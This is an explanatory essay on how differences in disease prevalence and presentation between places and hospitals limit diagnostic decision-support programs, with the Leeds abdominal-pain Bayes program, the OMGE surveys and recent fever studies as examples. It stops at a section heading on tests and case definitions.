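# Differences in disease between places and times as a limit on diagnostic decision-support systems

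## What does a diagnostic system take from the patients it was built on?

A diagnostic decision-support system is a computer program that takes a patient's findings (symptoms, physical signs, test results) and returns probable diagnoses or advice to a clinician or to the patient. Researchers have built such programs since about 1960, with congenital heart disease, goitre and jaundice among the early subjects. Many use the records of past patients whose final diagnosis is no longer in doubt. A statistical method turns those records into a rule for diagnosing new patients.

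A diagnostic program may be used on patients who live somewhere other than where its original patients lived. Some diseases are more common in one place than another, and the same disease can produce a given symptom more often in one place than another. Multinational surveys begun in the 1970s documented both kinds of difference, and in 1981 the researchers who ran them argued that this threatened the wide use of any diagnostic program. Judging that argument requires knowing what a program takes from its original patients. The abdominal-pain program that a group in Leeds, England, put into a trial in 1971 and described in 1972 is a useful example because its medical knowledge was simple enough to write out as a table of percentages.

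### The Leeds program

F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon by training who worked on clinical information at the University of Leeds, led the group. He chose to work on acute abdominal pain, which Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, define as previously undiagnosed pain that has lasted a week or less before the patient sees a doctor. More than a thousand conditions can cause it, but three labels cover over 80% of hospital cases: appendicitis, acute inflammation of the gallbladder, and "non-specific abdominal pain", meaning pain with no identified serious cause. A mistake can lead a surgeon to operate on a healthy person or to wait so long that the appendix bursts.

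The subject suited a diagnostic program for practical reasons. Cases were plentiful and the list of likely diseases was short. Doctors mostly made the diagnosis from the patient's history and a physical examination, with little laboratory work, and an operation usually showed whose diagnosis was correct.

The doctor began with a structured form. Liu and colleagues count 36 items on it, including sex, age, where the pain started, how long it had lasted, temperature, tenderness and bowel sounds. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a 1999 commentary by Hasman, describes how the group chose these items. They checked every candidate finding for observer variation (disagreement between doctors about what they were seeing), dropped those that clinicians interpreted quite differently, and wrote precise definitions for the rest. The percentages depended on this step, because a figure for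 "rigid abdomen" is meaningless if doctors use the term differently. Doctors who used the form seemed to diagnose better even without the computer, probably, in Hasman's view, because they gathered more of the relevant facts.

Liu and colleagues identify the program's training data as a series of 600 past patients with acute abdominal pain. From records like these, the group could work out how many patients had each disease and what share of the patients with that disease had each finding. The program combined these figures with the new patient's form and printed a probability for each of seven diagnoses: appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, small-bowel obstruction, pancreatitis, perforated ulcer, diverticular disease and non-specific pain. A research assistant did the typing at first, and the clinician needed no mathematics and was free to ignore the printout.

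### From findings to a probability

The two sorts of count are called *prevalence* and *presentation*. Prevalence is the share of patients in a given setting who have a disease, and it can vary considerably between settings. In British figures that Liu and colleagues reproduce, appendicitis accounted for 26.3% of patients with acute abdominal pain who went directly to a surgical ward and 18.9% of those who came in through an emergency department. Presentation is how often each symptom, sign or test result occurs in patients who have a given disease.

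To see how they combine, suppose 1,000 people come to a hospital with abdominal pain and 200 of them have appendicitis. The doctor asks all 1,000 whether the pain has moved to the lower right of the belly.

| | Appendicitis | No appendicitis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain has moved | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Pain has not moved | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Before the doctor asks anything, a patient's chance of appendicitis is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. This is the *prior probability*, and here it equals the prevalence. Among the 200 people whose pain has moved, 120 have appendicitis, so their *posterior probability*, the probability once the finding is known, is 60%. Among the 800 whose pain has not moved, 80 have it, so a negative answer lowers the probability from 20% to 10%.

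The finding's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who have it: 120 of 200, or 60%. Its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease who lack it: 720 of 800, or 90%. The *likelihood ratio* compares how often the finding occurs in the two groups. Moving pain occurs in 60% of patients with appendicitis and in 10% of the others, which gives a ratio of 6. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability at the heart of the Leeds program, is shortest when written in odds:

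posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 4, which is 60% again.

With several diseases and many findings the arithmetic gets longer but no deeper. For each disease D on the list, the program multiplies the prior by the frequency of every observed finding in that disease:

score of D = P(D) × P(finding 1 | D) × P(finding 2 | D) × …

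Here P(D) is the prior probability of disease D, and P(finding | D) is the share of patients with D who have that finding. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives probabilities that add up to 100%, even when the patient has a disease that is not on the list. In that case, every one of the probabilities is misleading.

Multiplying the frequencies in this way is valid only if the findings are independent within each disease. Among patients with appendicitis, for example, those whose pain has moved must be exactly as likely as the rest to have a tender abdomen. Nobody believes this is true of real patients, but without the assumption the system would need an impossible amount of data. If all 36 items had only yes-or-no answers, there would be 2³⁶ possible combinations, about 69 billion, and no hospital could observe how often each one occurs in appendicitis. With independence, 36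 percentages for each disease are enough.

Multiplying the odds once for each answer can count the same evidence twice. In the extreme case, a form has two differently worded questions about the same moving pain. The second answer adds no information, so the true probability stays at 60%, but the program would multiply the odds by 6 twice, reach 36 to 4, and print 90%.

That error damages the system's calibration but not its discrimination. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 30% of the patients given a 30% chance of a disease should turn out to have it. With the doubled question, predictions of 90% come true 60% of the time, so the system's probabilities should not be taken at face value. *Discrimination* is how well a system ranks patients who have the disease above patients who don't. It is unchanged here because everyone whose pain has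 moved still ranks above everyone whose pain has not.

The simple Bayes method, which assumes that symptoms are independent within each disease, has been hard to beat. This may be because picking the most probable disease requires only the right ranking, so overconfident probabilities do not reduce accuracy. In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher applied a method without that assumption to hospital records of acute abdominal pain. The CLRC, a machine-learning research centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed a program with an Edinburgh hospital from the records of 6,387 patients, covering 33 symptoms and nine possible diseases. It reports that the simple Bayes version was right 74% of the time and the main version 65%, compared with 76% for consultants and 61% for junior doctors.

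### The trial

From January to early December 1971, de Dombal's group followed 304 patients who were admitted to one surgical unit at the General Infirmary at Leeds as emergencies with abdominal pain. When the registrar, a surgeon in mid-training, first examined a patient, the researchers entered the findings into the computer. They did not show the clinical team the printout, so it could not influence treatment. They then waited for the final diagnosis, which usually came from an operation.

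The program's most probable diagnosis was correct in 279 of the 304 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was correct in 242, or 79.6%.

| Final diagnosis | Patients | Program correct | Senior clinician correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific pain | 149 | 136 | 117 |
| Appendicitis | 85 | 84 | 75 |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 17 | 16 | 17 |
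| Pancreatitis | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Perforated ulcer | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Diverticular disease | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the gap comes from the top two rows. Senior clinicians mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis in 27 cases, and the program did so in six. The group estimated that the surgeons would have performed six needless operations if they had followed the computer, instead of the more than twenty they did perform. The surgeons also kept six patients with appendicitis under observation for over eight hours before deciding to operate.

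In some respects the comparison put the program at a disadvantage. Senior clinicians often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The registrars, who used the same facts at the same time as the computer, were right 77.0% of the time. The group also counted as failures eight patients whose diseases were not on the program's list and two for whom the doctors could not agree on what to enter. Excluding these ten would have raised the program's accuracy to 94.9%.

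The test conditions also favoured the program. Its builders ran the test themselves, and Liu and colleagues class it as a trial on new patients in the centre where the group had developed the tool. Referral habits in 1971 were presumably close to those when the database was compiled, and the local doctors already knew what the words on the form meant. The 91.8% figure therefore describes the program's performance on Leeds patients. It is the proportion of first choices that were correct, so it does not show whether the printed probabilities were well calibrated.

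### Records against experts' estimates

Building the table by counting patients was slow, so several researchers at the time proposed asking experienced surgeons instead. These surgeons had seen hundreds of cases of appendicitis and could estimate how often the pain moves. If their estimates were good enough, large surveys would be unnecessary.

Hasman recounts that the Leeds group ran its program once with probabilities estimated by clinicians and once with figures from real patients. The program performed significantly worse with the clinicians' estimates, and the group concluded that there was still no substitute for large surveys of real cases.

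The table that worked was built from counts, which summarise the patients seen in particular places and years, and not from expert opinion, which might at least have been taken as a summary of medicine in general. Hasman reports that when groups elsewhere tried decision trees, discriminant analysis and other techniques in the same period, differences in performance came less from the choice of method than from the relevance of the data.

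### Systems without a table

Few later systems contain anything as legible as the Leeds percentages. They hold the same information in other forms.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, is the closest relative. Liu and colleagues show the connection by taking logarithms of Bayes' theorem, which turns the multiplication into a sum:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + β₁ ln(LR₁) + β₂ ln(LR₂) + …

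LR₁ and LR₂ are the likelihood ratios of the separate findings. Each β is a correction estimated from the training cases. It can reduce the weight of a finding that largely repeats another, which corrects for the double counting. The prior odds are still the first term, but in a fitted model they are usually part of a constant that most users never look at.

Prior probabilities are even harder to see in a bedside score. The Alvarado score for appendicitis, published in 1986, needs no computer. Tenderness in the lower right abdomen and a raised white-cell count earn two points each, six other findings earn one each, and a total of 7 or 8 means "probably appendicitis". The score includes no explicit probabilities, but Alvarado derived the weights from 305 hospital patients in Philadelphia, 82% of whom had appendicitis, compared with 28% of the patients in the Leeds trial. The meaning of "probably"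 therefore depends on that 82%. Liu and colleagues note that rules that merely assign a patient to "disease" or "no disease" have a related drawback, because they offer no direct way to adjust the answer when the prior probability is different.

A neural network adjusts large numbers of internal weights until its outputs fit the training cases, and even its builders cannot easily find the medical content in those weights. Schwartz, Wiles and colleagues (1993), in *Connectionist, rule-based and Bayesian decision aids*, applied neural networks and a program that builds decision trees to the same patient data, and remarked that the networks' knowledge is mathematical in form and hard to interpret in medical terms. That knowledge still comes from the patients. If a network were trained on the 1,000 invented patients above, using only the answer about moving pain and the final diagnosis, the outputs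 that fit best would be 60% for "yes" and 10% for "no". Both depend on the 20% prevalence and on how often each group has moving pain, but the network does not store these figures separately, and nobody could work out the 20% from the two outputs alone.

A large language model learns by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text, rather than by going through such a list of cases. The text includes textbooks, case reports and people's accounts of their own illnesses. Whatever the model learns about how common a disease is, or how it usually appears, reflects what those writers chose to write down and which patients they had in mind.

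## What did the multinational surveys find, and what did their authors conclude?

The Leeds percentages came from patients in one English city. Finding out whether other cities would yield the same percentages required collecting cases in many countries with the same form and definitions. The Research Committee of the World Organisation of Gastroenterology (OMGE, from its French name) undertook this in the 1970s, and de Dombal's group in Leeds did the analysis.

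### How the surveys worked

The best-documented survey covered acute abdominal pain. Every centre followed a common protocol, and the organisers circulated definitions of the terms in advance, as the Leeds group had done for its own form. The doctors recorded about 98% of the possible items, a very high rate for forms that surgeons complete during emergencies. They sent the cases to Leeds, where a central team ran them through a computer-aided analysis.

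By 1982 the team had accepted 8,480 cases from 15 countries. By 1986 it had received 10,682 and accepted 10,320, from more than 200 doctors in 26 centres and 17 countries. The national series varied in size, with 893 patients in Mexico's and 311 in Thailand's, and a Finnish extension of the survey covered 1,333. The work also produced a worldwide database of 6,097 patients with abdominal pain, which a diagnostic program could use instead of figures from a single hospital.

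OMGE ran parallel surveys of two other conditions, inflammatory bowel disease and upper gastrointestinal bleeding. Inflammatory bowel disease is a long-lasting inflammation of the gut whose main forms are ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease. Upper gastrointestinal bleeding comes from the gullet, the stomach or the first part of the small intestine.

### The 1981 paper

While the surveys were still growing, de Dombal, Staniland and Clamp (1981) set out their implications for diagnostic programs in *Geographical Variation in Disease Presentation*. They had data on about 6,000 patients with abdominal pain, 1,500 with inflammatory bowel disease and 1,300 with upper gastrointestinal bleeding. They found geographical differences in both the prior probability of the diseases and the probability of each symptom given the disease, which are the two sets of numbers in the Leeds table. They judged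 these differences great enough to be a "considerable potential threat" to the widespread introduction of any automated decision-making system.

"Any" is a strong word for evidence from three conditions in one branch of medicine, but the conditions differ enough that a flaw in one questionnaire could not easily produce variation in all three. Abdominal pain is a sudden complaint with many possible causes, inflammatory bowel disease can last for decades, and bleeding is an emergency in which the doctor knows what is happening but often not where. The researchers also had interests on both sides. They had spent a decade building the kind of program they were warning about, but they also ran the surveys and ended by asking for more.

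The same disease can produce different symptoms in different places because the patients differ. Doctors may find this harder to accept than differences in how common diseases are, since an inflamed appendix is presumably the same thing in Leeds and in Bangkok. Liu and colleagues report that only a third of children with appendicitis have the classic symptoms. They also report that the appendix perforates in 55–70% of older patients with appendicitis, compared with about 20% of cases overall, and attribute this to delays and to the difficulty of diagnosing it correctly. Two hospitals whose patients differed only in age would therefore record different symptom frequencies for the same disease. By 1986 the OMGE team was analysing children and elderly patients separately.

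### How large were the differences?

Liu and colleagues give some idea of how large these differences are by comparing two British series with a worldwide sample of patients admitted to hospital with acute abdominal pain. The worldwide sample has 10,320 patients, the same number OMGE had accepted by 1986, so it is almost certainly the OMGE survey.

| Cause of pain | UK, direct to surgical ward (552 patients) | UK, through emergency department (991) | Worldwide (10,320) |
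|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific pain | 50.5% | 53.7% | 34.0% |
| Appendicitis | 26.3% | 18.9% | 28.1% |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 7.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 3.6% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Perforated ulcer | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Pancreatitis | 2.9% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Diverticular disease | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Urinary problems | – | 5.5% | – |
| Gynaecological problems | – | 4.9% | 4.0% |
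| Other | 4.0% | 1.2% | 13.3% |

The worldwide figures for the main surgical diseases are within about two percentage points of those for British surgical wards, so differences between places seem at first to be only a small threat to diagnostic systems. The figures for appendicitis differ more between the two British routes into hospital than between the British wards and the world.

The ratio of appendicitis to non-specific pain (the top and bottom rows) differs between the samples. For every 100 patients with non-specific pain, the British emergency-department series had 35 with appendicitis, the British ward series had 52 and the worldwide sample had 83. This is a problem for the Leeds program because most of its advantage over senior clinicians came from telling these two diagnoses apart.

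The Leeds program could choose among only seven diagnoses. In the worldwide sample, 17% of patients had something else, compared with 4% of the patients who went straight to a British ward and under 3% of those in the Leeds trial. The program would necessarily misdiagnose every such patient, so its accuracy on the worldwide sample could not exceed 83%, no matter how its percentages were adjusted.

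A worldwide average also hides differences between countries. If appendicitis accounted for 15% of cases in half the centres and 41% in the other half, and each half contributed the same number of cases, the average would be 28%, similar to the British figure.

### The call for larger series

In 1981, de Dombal and colleagues saw an urgent need for large multinational series of cases, with reproducible definitions of diseases and symptoms set in advance. They offered their own surveys as evidence that such databases were worth having, and did not tell hospitals to give up on diagnostic programs.

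A worldwide sample is appealing partly because it includes more patients with uncommon diseases. In the Leeds trial, one surgical unit saw seven patients with perforated ulcers in about eleven months. At that rate, it would take about thirteen years to see 100. Even 100 patients give only a rough estimate of how common a symptom is. If 60 of them have it, the true frequency could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Thailand's 311 patients would include about eight with perforated ulcers if the disease was as common there as in the worldwide sample, and the margin of error for the same symptom would be more than thirty percentage points either way. With the 253 perforated ulcer patients in the worldwide sample, the margin is six points.

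However, the six-point margin applies to an average over 17 countries. If presentation differs between them, the average may describe none of them well, and adding more patients from the same mixture will not help. Pooling is still useful when a program is going to a new hospital about which nothing is known. If the frequency of a symptom varies at random from place to place around a common mean, using that mean instead of the figure from one other hospital halves the expected squared error. Pooling therefore makes a program less dependent on the peculiarities of the place where it was developed, but provides no information about how the new hospital differs from the average.

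In *Prognostic Factors in Upper G.I. Bleeding*, de Dombal, Clarke and colleagues (1986) pooled records of 4,010 patients to predict who would bleed again and who would die. The records came from 185 clinicians in 44 centres and 21 countries between 1980 and 1982. Age, a history of heart or liver disease, confusion and dehydration on admission, jaundice and fluid in the abdomen all affected the outlook. By combining such factors on a computer, the researchers identified a high-risk group in which 63.8% bled again and 30.0% died, and a low-risk group in which 4% bled again and nobody died. This method separated the pooled patients very well, but a doctor in any one of the 44 centres would also need to know whether high-risk patients there had a 30% chance of dying, which the pooled rate doesn't show.

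### The European databases

The European Community then funded a similar project, a "Concerted Action" on acute abdominal pain coordinated from Leeds. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's public record of the research it funds, more than 450 clinicians and scientists from 64 institutions in 19 countries took part. They agreed on a minimum set of facts to collect from each patient, a definition for each clinical feature and criteria for diagnosing each disease. They translated the resulting form into most major European languages.

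The target was at least 10,000 patients with pain lasting less than a week, so that the database would hold at least 100 cases of every disease that accounted for more than 0.9% of the total. The participants collected 15,000. They also planned to compare the doctors' diagnoses, made at first contact and again after the usual investigations, with the final diagnosis. They would do the same for the computer's predictions and study how the European database affected the accuracy of those predictions.

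CORDIS lists these benefits at the participating institutions: 40% fewer diagnostic errors, two-fifths fewer unnecessary operations and half as many perforations among patients with appendicitis. The cause is hard to identify because the comparison was with "unaided baseline or national figures". A hospital that joins a project on abdominal pain is likely to take more care over it, and in Leeds the structured form seemed to improve diagnosis even without the computer. The gains may be real, but the multinational percentages may have contributed little to them.

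The prevalence figures are more useful for the question of geography. Zorman, Pohorec and colleagues (2012) brought together three databases, mainly to train classifiers on one and test them on the others. The smallest was a German set from the Concerted Action, collected on a form based on the original OMGE chart. The other two came from later German and European projects that used enhanced versions of that form.

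| Where the patients were | Patients | Basis of the final diagnosis | Appendicitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six surgical departments in Germany | 1,254 | Operation, special investigations, course in hospital | 211 (16.8%) |
| 14 centres in Germany | 2,286 | Diagnosis at discharge | 519 (22.7%) |
| 16 centres in central and eastern Europe | 4,020 | Diagnosis at discharge | 1,628 (40.5%) |

Appendicitis was more than twice as common among the central and eastern European patients as in the six German departments. The odds were about 2 to 3 in central and eastern Europe and 1 to 5 in the German departments, a more than threefold difference. The prevalence among all 7,560 patients was 31.2%, nearly nine percentage points from the closest prevalence among the three groups.

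The two German figures also differ from each other by 5.9 points, and with this many patients the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Differences between countries don't explain it either, because both groups of hospitals were in Germany. The database from the 14 centres included more complicated cases that general hospitals had referred to university hospitals. The two projects also settled the final diagnosis differently. In the six departments, researchers followed up patients with non-specific pain through readmission data and telephone interviews, while the 14 centres relied on the diagnosis at discharge.

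That objection is weaker against the comparison between the 14 German centres and central and eastern Europe, because those two projects collected their data in the same way and both used the discharge diagnosis. The gap between them is still 17.8 points. However, the patients who reached hospital may have differed, and doctors may have used the word "appendicitis" differently even on a common form.

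Using a common form did not guarantee uniform data, either. Zorman and colleagues could use only 18 findings from the history, examination and blood count, because each of the others had more than 10% of its values missing. The central and eastern European project also had to express its terminology in ten languages, and each translation could change a definition.

### What can a volunteer hospital show about a country?

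OMGE's 26 centres were volunteer hospitals in 17 countries, so at least eight countries had only one centre each. The national figure for each of those countries is a single hospital's figure, so it can't show whether patients in Thailand, for example, differ from patients in England or whether one hospital differs from another. In the German databases, two groups of hospitals, each larger than a typical national contribution to OMGE, differed by almost six points on appendicitis, which suggests that differences within a country can be substantial.

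Surgeons who volunteer to fill in long forms for a team in Leeds are probably not typical, either. They are likely to be interested in diagnosing abdominal pain, and may work in teaching hospitals that receive difficult cases. To measure how common a disease is in a population, researchers would have to find every new case in a defined area, including the people who never reached a hospital.

Most people with abdominal pain never reach a hospital. Liu and colleagues give rough, illustrative figures for the risk that the pain has a serious cause: 0.1% in the community, 1% among patients who see a general practitioner and 10% among those at a hospital. In general practice, inflammation of the stomach or bowel, indigestion and period pain make up over 90% of cases. The OMGE surveys therefore could not supply the prior probabilities for a program for family doctors or for patients at home, in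 any country.

These weaknesses matter much less for a diagnostic program, though, than for a study of national health, because a program is used in a particular hospital, with its own catchment area, referral habits and doctors filling in the form. If the figures differ between hospitals, the program has a problem, whatever the reason for the difference. It could have the same problem after moving to another hospital in the same city. The surveys were well suited to detecting differences between hospitals but poorly suited to showing that national borders had much to do with them, so "geographical variation" may be too narrow a name for what they found.

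### The argument and its two readings

Put into steps, the case against assuming that a program will travel runs as follows:

1. Prevalence differs between places: the same complaint has different causes in different proportions.
2. Presentation differs between places: patients with the same disease have a given symptom, sign or test result more often in some places than in others.
3. The output of a diagnostic system depends on the prevalence and the presentation among the patients it was built on.
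4. Therefore, a system's accuracy at home is not, by itself, a ground for expecting the same accuracy elsewhere.

The claim about prevalence is secure. The European databases alone are enough to establish it for hospital patients, even allowing generously for differences in referral and definitions. The claim about the system's output is true of the Leeds program because of how the program is built, and the same is true, less obviously, of any system that learns from cases.

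The tables above contain only prevalences, so they cannot support the claim about presentation, which rests on what de Dombal and colleagues reported in 1981 from their three surveys. This claim also matters more in practice, because symptom frequencies are harder to replace than prior probabilities. A hospital that distrusts a program's prior probabilities can replace all seven by counting its own diagnoses for a year or two. Replacing the symptom frequencies would mean estimating at least 252 percentages (36 items for each of seven diseases), some of them for diseases that the hospital sees seven times a year.

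The conclusion can mean two things. The stronger reading is that a program that works in Leeds will work badly in Mexico. The four steps do not establish that. The differences would also have to be large, affect the findings on which the program relies most, and change its first choice of diagnosis as well as the percentage printed next to it. Changes in several numbers might partly cancel out. A program that is right 92% of the time at home could also lose some accuracy elsewhere and still do better than the local doctors, who are the relevant comparison.

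On the weak reading, accuracy in one hospital cannot be assumed to transfer to another. The program might work in Mexico, but the Leeds results are not enough to show that it would. The four steps support this conclusion, which matters because a trial in one hospital was the usual evidence that a program worked. Accuracy at the original hospital is still useful evidence, because a program that fails where it was built is a poor candidate for use elsewhere. The conclusion could also change if many programs kept their accuracy in new hospitals, since that would be a reason to expect the next one to do the same.

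The 1981 wording fits the weak reading, since a "potential" threat may not materialise. What the researchers did later fits it too. By 1986, decision-support and teaching programs from the OMGE survey were available or in use in ten countries. In *Computer-aided decision support in acute abdominal pain*, De Dombal (1990) still argued that computer support was needed and feasible, by then citing studies of nearly 100,000 patients.

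## How much do diseases differ between places today, and how much is an artefact?

The OMGE surveys date from the 1970s and 1980s and covered three gut conditions. Recent figures are most plentiful for infectious diseases, which can vary much more from place to place. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the number of malaria cases in 2025 at 287 million, according to Xinhua's *Malaria gains under pressure as disease changes and progress slows* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaria deaths climb to 634,000 as funding falls short* (2026) reports that Africa had 94% of them. According to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026), 47 countries are certified free of malaria. Tuberculosis is less concentrated, but Deccan Herald reports from WHO's 2025 figures that eight countries had 67% of the world's cases and India alone had 25%.

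A diagnostic program cannot use such figures directly. It needs the proportion of a clinic's fever patients who have malaria, and a continent's total gives little idea of that. *Assessing the influence of rapid diagnostic test (RDT) accuracy on malaria misdiagnosis* cites a study in Cambodia, where about 47% of 1,193 fever patients had malaria, and another in Tanzania, where only 14 of 870 (1.6%) did, although the world totals would suggest a higher proportion in Tanzania.

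Neighbouring countries can differ almost as much. *Diagnosing acute and prevalent HIV-1 infection in young African adults seeking care* lists four surveys from 2005 and 2006 that used the same definition of fever in people over 15. Malaria tests were positive in 0.9% of these patients in Benin, 4.2% in Tanzania, 18.0% in Burkina Faso and about 26% in Côte d'Ivoire. Benin and Burkina Faso share a border. The figures are old. The samples are also small (213 people in Benin, 120 in Côte d'Ivoire), but sampling error could not produce a gap that large.

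More recently, the FIEBRE study enrolled 7,851 patients with a fever in Laos, Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe between 2018 and 2021, using the same protocol in all four countries. Crump, Mogeni and colleagues (2025), in *Leptospirosis Prevalence and Risk Factors Among Patients Presenting With Fever*, tested these patients for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection people catch from animal urine or from water or soil contaminated with it. They confirmed it in 4.6% of patients in Laos, 1.2% in Zimbabwe, 1.0% in Malawi and 0.3% in Mozambique. Occupation probably explains some of the difference, since the odds of infection were about six times higher among patients who worked in rice fields.

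Appendicitis varies less than these infections. *Pattern of Acute Abdominal Pain among Patients Attending to the Emergency Department* (Samal, Rawal and Shrestha, 2021) reviewed six months of registers at a hospital in the mountains of Nepal and found appendicitis in 25 of 215 patients with acute abdominal pain (11.6%). The British emergency-department figure was 18.9%, and the central and eastern European figure 40.5%.

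### The same disease with different findings

Evidence on how diseases present is scarcer, because researchers have to examine many patients with a confirmed diagnosis in the same way in more than one place. FIEBRE did this for leptospirosis. A PCR test, which detects the bacterium's DNA in the blood, was positive in 14 of the 88 Lao patients with the disease (16%) and 24 of the 46 African patients (52%). A program that used the African percentage in Laos would overestimate how strongly a negative PCR counts against leptospirosis.

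The stage at which patients arrive could explain this difference. The bacterium circulates in the blood early in the illness and antibodies appear later, so patients who wait longer before going to hospital are less likely to have a positive PCR. The strains also differed, with antibodies pointing mainly to the Australis group in Laos and to the Ballum and Icterohemorrhagiae groups in Africa. Crump and colleagues did not set out to separate these explanations, and both may be right.

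The strain of malaria parasite affects test results. Common rapid tests miss parasites that lack certain genes, as Xinhua notes, so the same test will miss more infections where those parasites are widespread.

Immunity also complicates malaria, because people who have had many infections can carry the parasite without feeling ill. *Current Status of Malaria Control and Elimination in Africa* cites a survey of 8,816 Mozambican children under ten, of whom 52.4% were infected but only 9.4% had a fever at the time. In such a place, roughly half of the children who come to a clinic with influenza or an ear infection would also test positive for malaria, compared with almost none where malaria is very rare. The frequency of this finding in patients with *other* diseases therefore depends on where they live.

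Dalrymple, Cameron and colleagues (2019), in *The contribution of non-malarial febrile illness co-infections to Plasmodium falciparum case counts*, estimated how often malaria causes the fever in children who carry the parasite. They took the fever rate among uninfected children as the rate due to other illnesses. If 20% of uninfected children and 30% of infected children have had a recent fever, other illnesses account for 20 of the 30 percentage points, and malaria for a third of the fevers in infected children. From survey data, they estimated that malaria causes about 82% of fevers in infected under-fives where hardly any children carry the parasite, but the share falls steeply as infection becomes more common. Across 41 surveys in 21 African countries, malaria caused only 37.7% of malaria-positive fevers among under-fives at public clinics.

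The method assumes that other illnesses are equally common in infected and uninfected children. But both the infection and other illnesses may well be more common in poor households, in which case some of the "excess" fevers would have other causes and the true share would be even lower than 37.7%.

Patients' age also matters because it affects both how a disease looks and how likely it is. Among FIEBRE patients aged 15 and over, 24% of those in Laos were at least 55 years old, compared with 6% in Malawi (Lal, Luangraj and colleagues, 2024, *Predicting mortality in febrile adults*). At clinics in western Kenya, 76.9% of malaria tests were positive among patients aged 5 to 14 and 45.4% among older patients (*Association between entomological indices and malaria test positivity rates in Western Kenya*). Two clinics in the same district could therefore record quite different malaria positivity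 rates if one served a school.

Coexisting disease varies more between the sites than age does. Lal and colleagues found HIV in 51% of the adult patients in Mozambique, 20% in Zimbabwe and 14% in Malawi. In Laos, under 1% reported having it. HIV weakens the immune system, which changes the infections people get and the signs they show. *Leptospirosis Incidence at Four Sites in Sub-Saharan Africa and South East Asia* explains that the organisers chose the sites partly for their differences in HIV and malaria, so these contrasts are probably larger than those between four clinics picked at random.

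A patient can also have two acute infections at once. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Dengue Virus Infection Among Febrile Patients* reports that 57 of 251 fever patients in southern Mali tested positive for dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes, and that 41 of those 57 also tested positive for malaria. Some of the 41 were probably carrying the malaria parasite without being ill from it. Others may have had both diseases, which is a problem for a program like the one from Leeds, because it divides 100% among the diagnoses as if exactly one were correct.

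Treatment before the visit can remove a finding. Dalrymple and colleagues corrected their data for feverish children who had been infected with malaria but had taken medicine for it and tested negative by the time an interviewer arrived. A clinic whose patients usually buy medicine at a shop first will also see negative tests in people who had been infected. Inherited differences also affect how ill people become. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene, which is common in much of Africa, are far less likely to become severely ill if they catch malaria.

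Inflammatory bowel disease, one of the three conditions in the OMGE surveys, still shows regional differences. Goldiș, Lupușoru and colleagues (2019), in *Geographic Distribution, Phenotype and Epidemiological Tendency in Inflammatory Bowel Disease Patients*, collected cases from ten university centres in Romania. In the north-east, 150 patients had Crohn's disease and 403 had ulcerative colitis, so Crohn's disease made up 27% of the combined total. In the Bucharest region, the numbers were 266 and 194, so it made up 58%. Whether this is a difference in prevalence or in presentation depends on whether Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis are separate diseases or two forms of one.

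The regional gap is also wider than the gap between continents reported in a review that Goldiș and colleagues quote. In that review, new cases of ulcerative colitis outnumber those of Crohn's disease by about two to one in Europe and roughly equal them in North America. Goldiș and colleagues found that smoking and being under 40 were associated with Crohn's disease in southern Romania. They also cite more than 100 genes that raise the risk of inflammatory bowel disease, but say that genes cannot fully explain how common it is.

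### Do only the records differ?

Some of these figures differ between places at least partly because hospitals select, test and label their patients differently. A sceptic could accept all the figures and still hold that only these practices differ, and that diseases are much the same everywhere.

Selection begins before anyone sees a doctor. According to *Assessing the influence of rapid diagnostic test (RDT) accuracy on malaria misdiagnosis*, most people who think they have malaria diagnose themselves, and most treatment happens at home. In Romania, many patients with bowel disease go to private doctors, whose cases never reached the university database. If people in Bucharest use private clinics more than people in the north-east do, that alone could shift the recorded balance between the two forms of the disease.

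The choice of clinic affects how often a test finds a pathogen, even within one city. *Acute febrile illness surveillance using TaqMan Array Cards* describes a study in Monrovia, Liberia, that used the same test for 28 pathogens at a hospital and a health centre. The test found at least one pathogen in 627 of 1,206 fever patients at the hospital (52%) and in 72 of 300 at the health centre (24%).

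Hasman lists referral among the problems that arose when the Leeds program moved to other hospitals. Different referral policies could produce different prior probabilities, and the quality of the program's advice depended on those probabilities. He adds that the program handled only a limited set of diagnoses, so a clinician first had to judge whether a patient was suitable for it. Two surgeons in the same hospital could therefore give it different mixtures of disease if one used it for every patient and the other only for likely appendicitis.

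Researchers select patients too. In *Patterns of antibiotic use for acute febrile illness in resource-limited settings*, which covered the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DR Congo), Kenya and Uganda, malaria accounted for 16% of patients in both DR Congo and Uganda. The protocol capped malaria at 20% of enrolments, so the matching figures don't show that malaria was equally common in the two countries. FIEBRE left out outpatients with diarrhoea and adult outpatients with certain chest symptoms, so its percentages describe only the remaining patients with fever. *Field Evaluation of Mobile Molecular Differential Tests in DRC and Nigeria* reports that the same portable laboratory found malaria in 23% of samples from DR Congo and 47% from Nigeria. But the Congolese samples came from an effort to control Ebola, while the team went to Nigeria specifically to confirm malaria.

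#### Tests and case definitions

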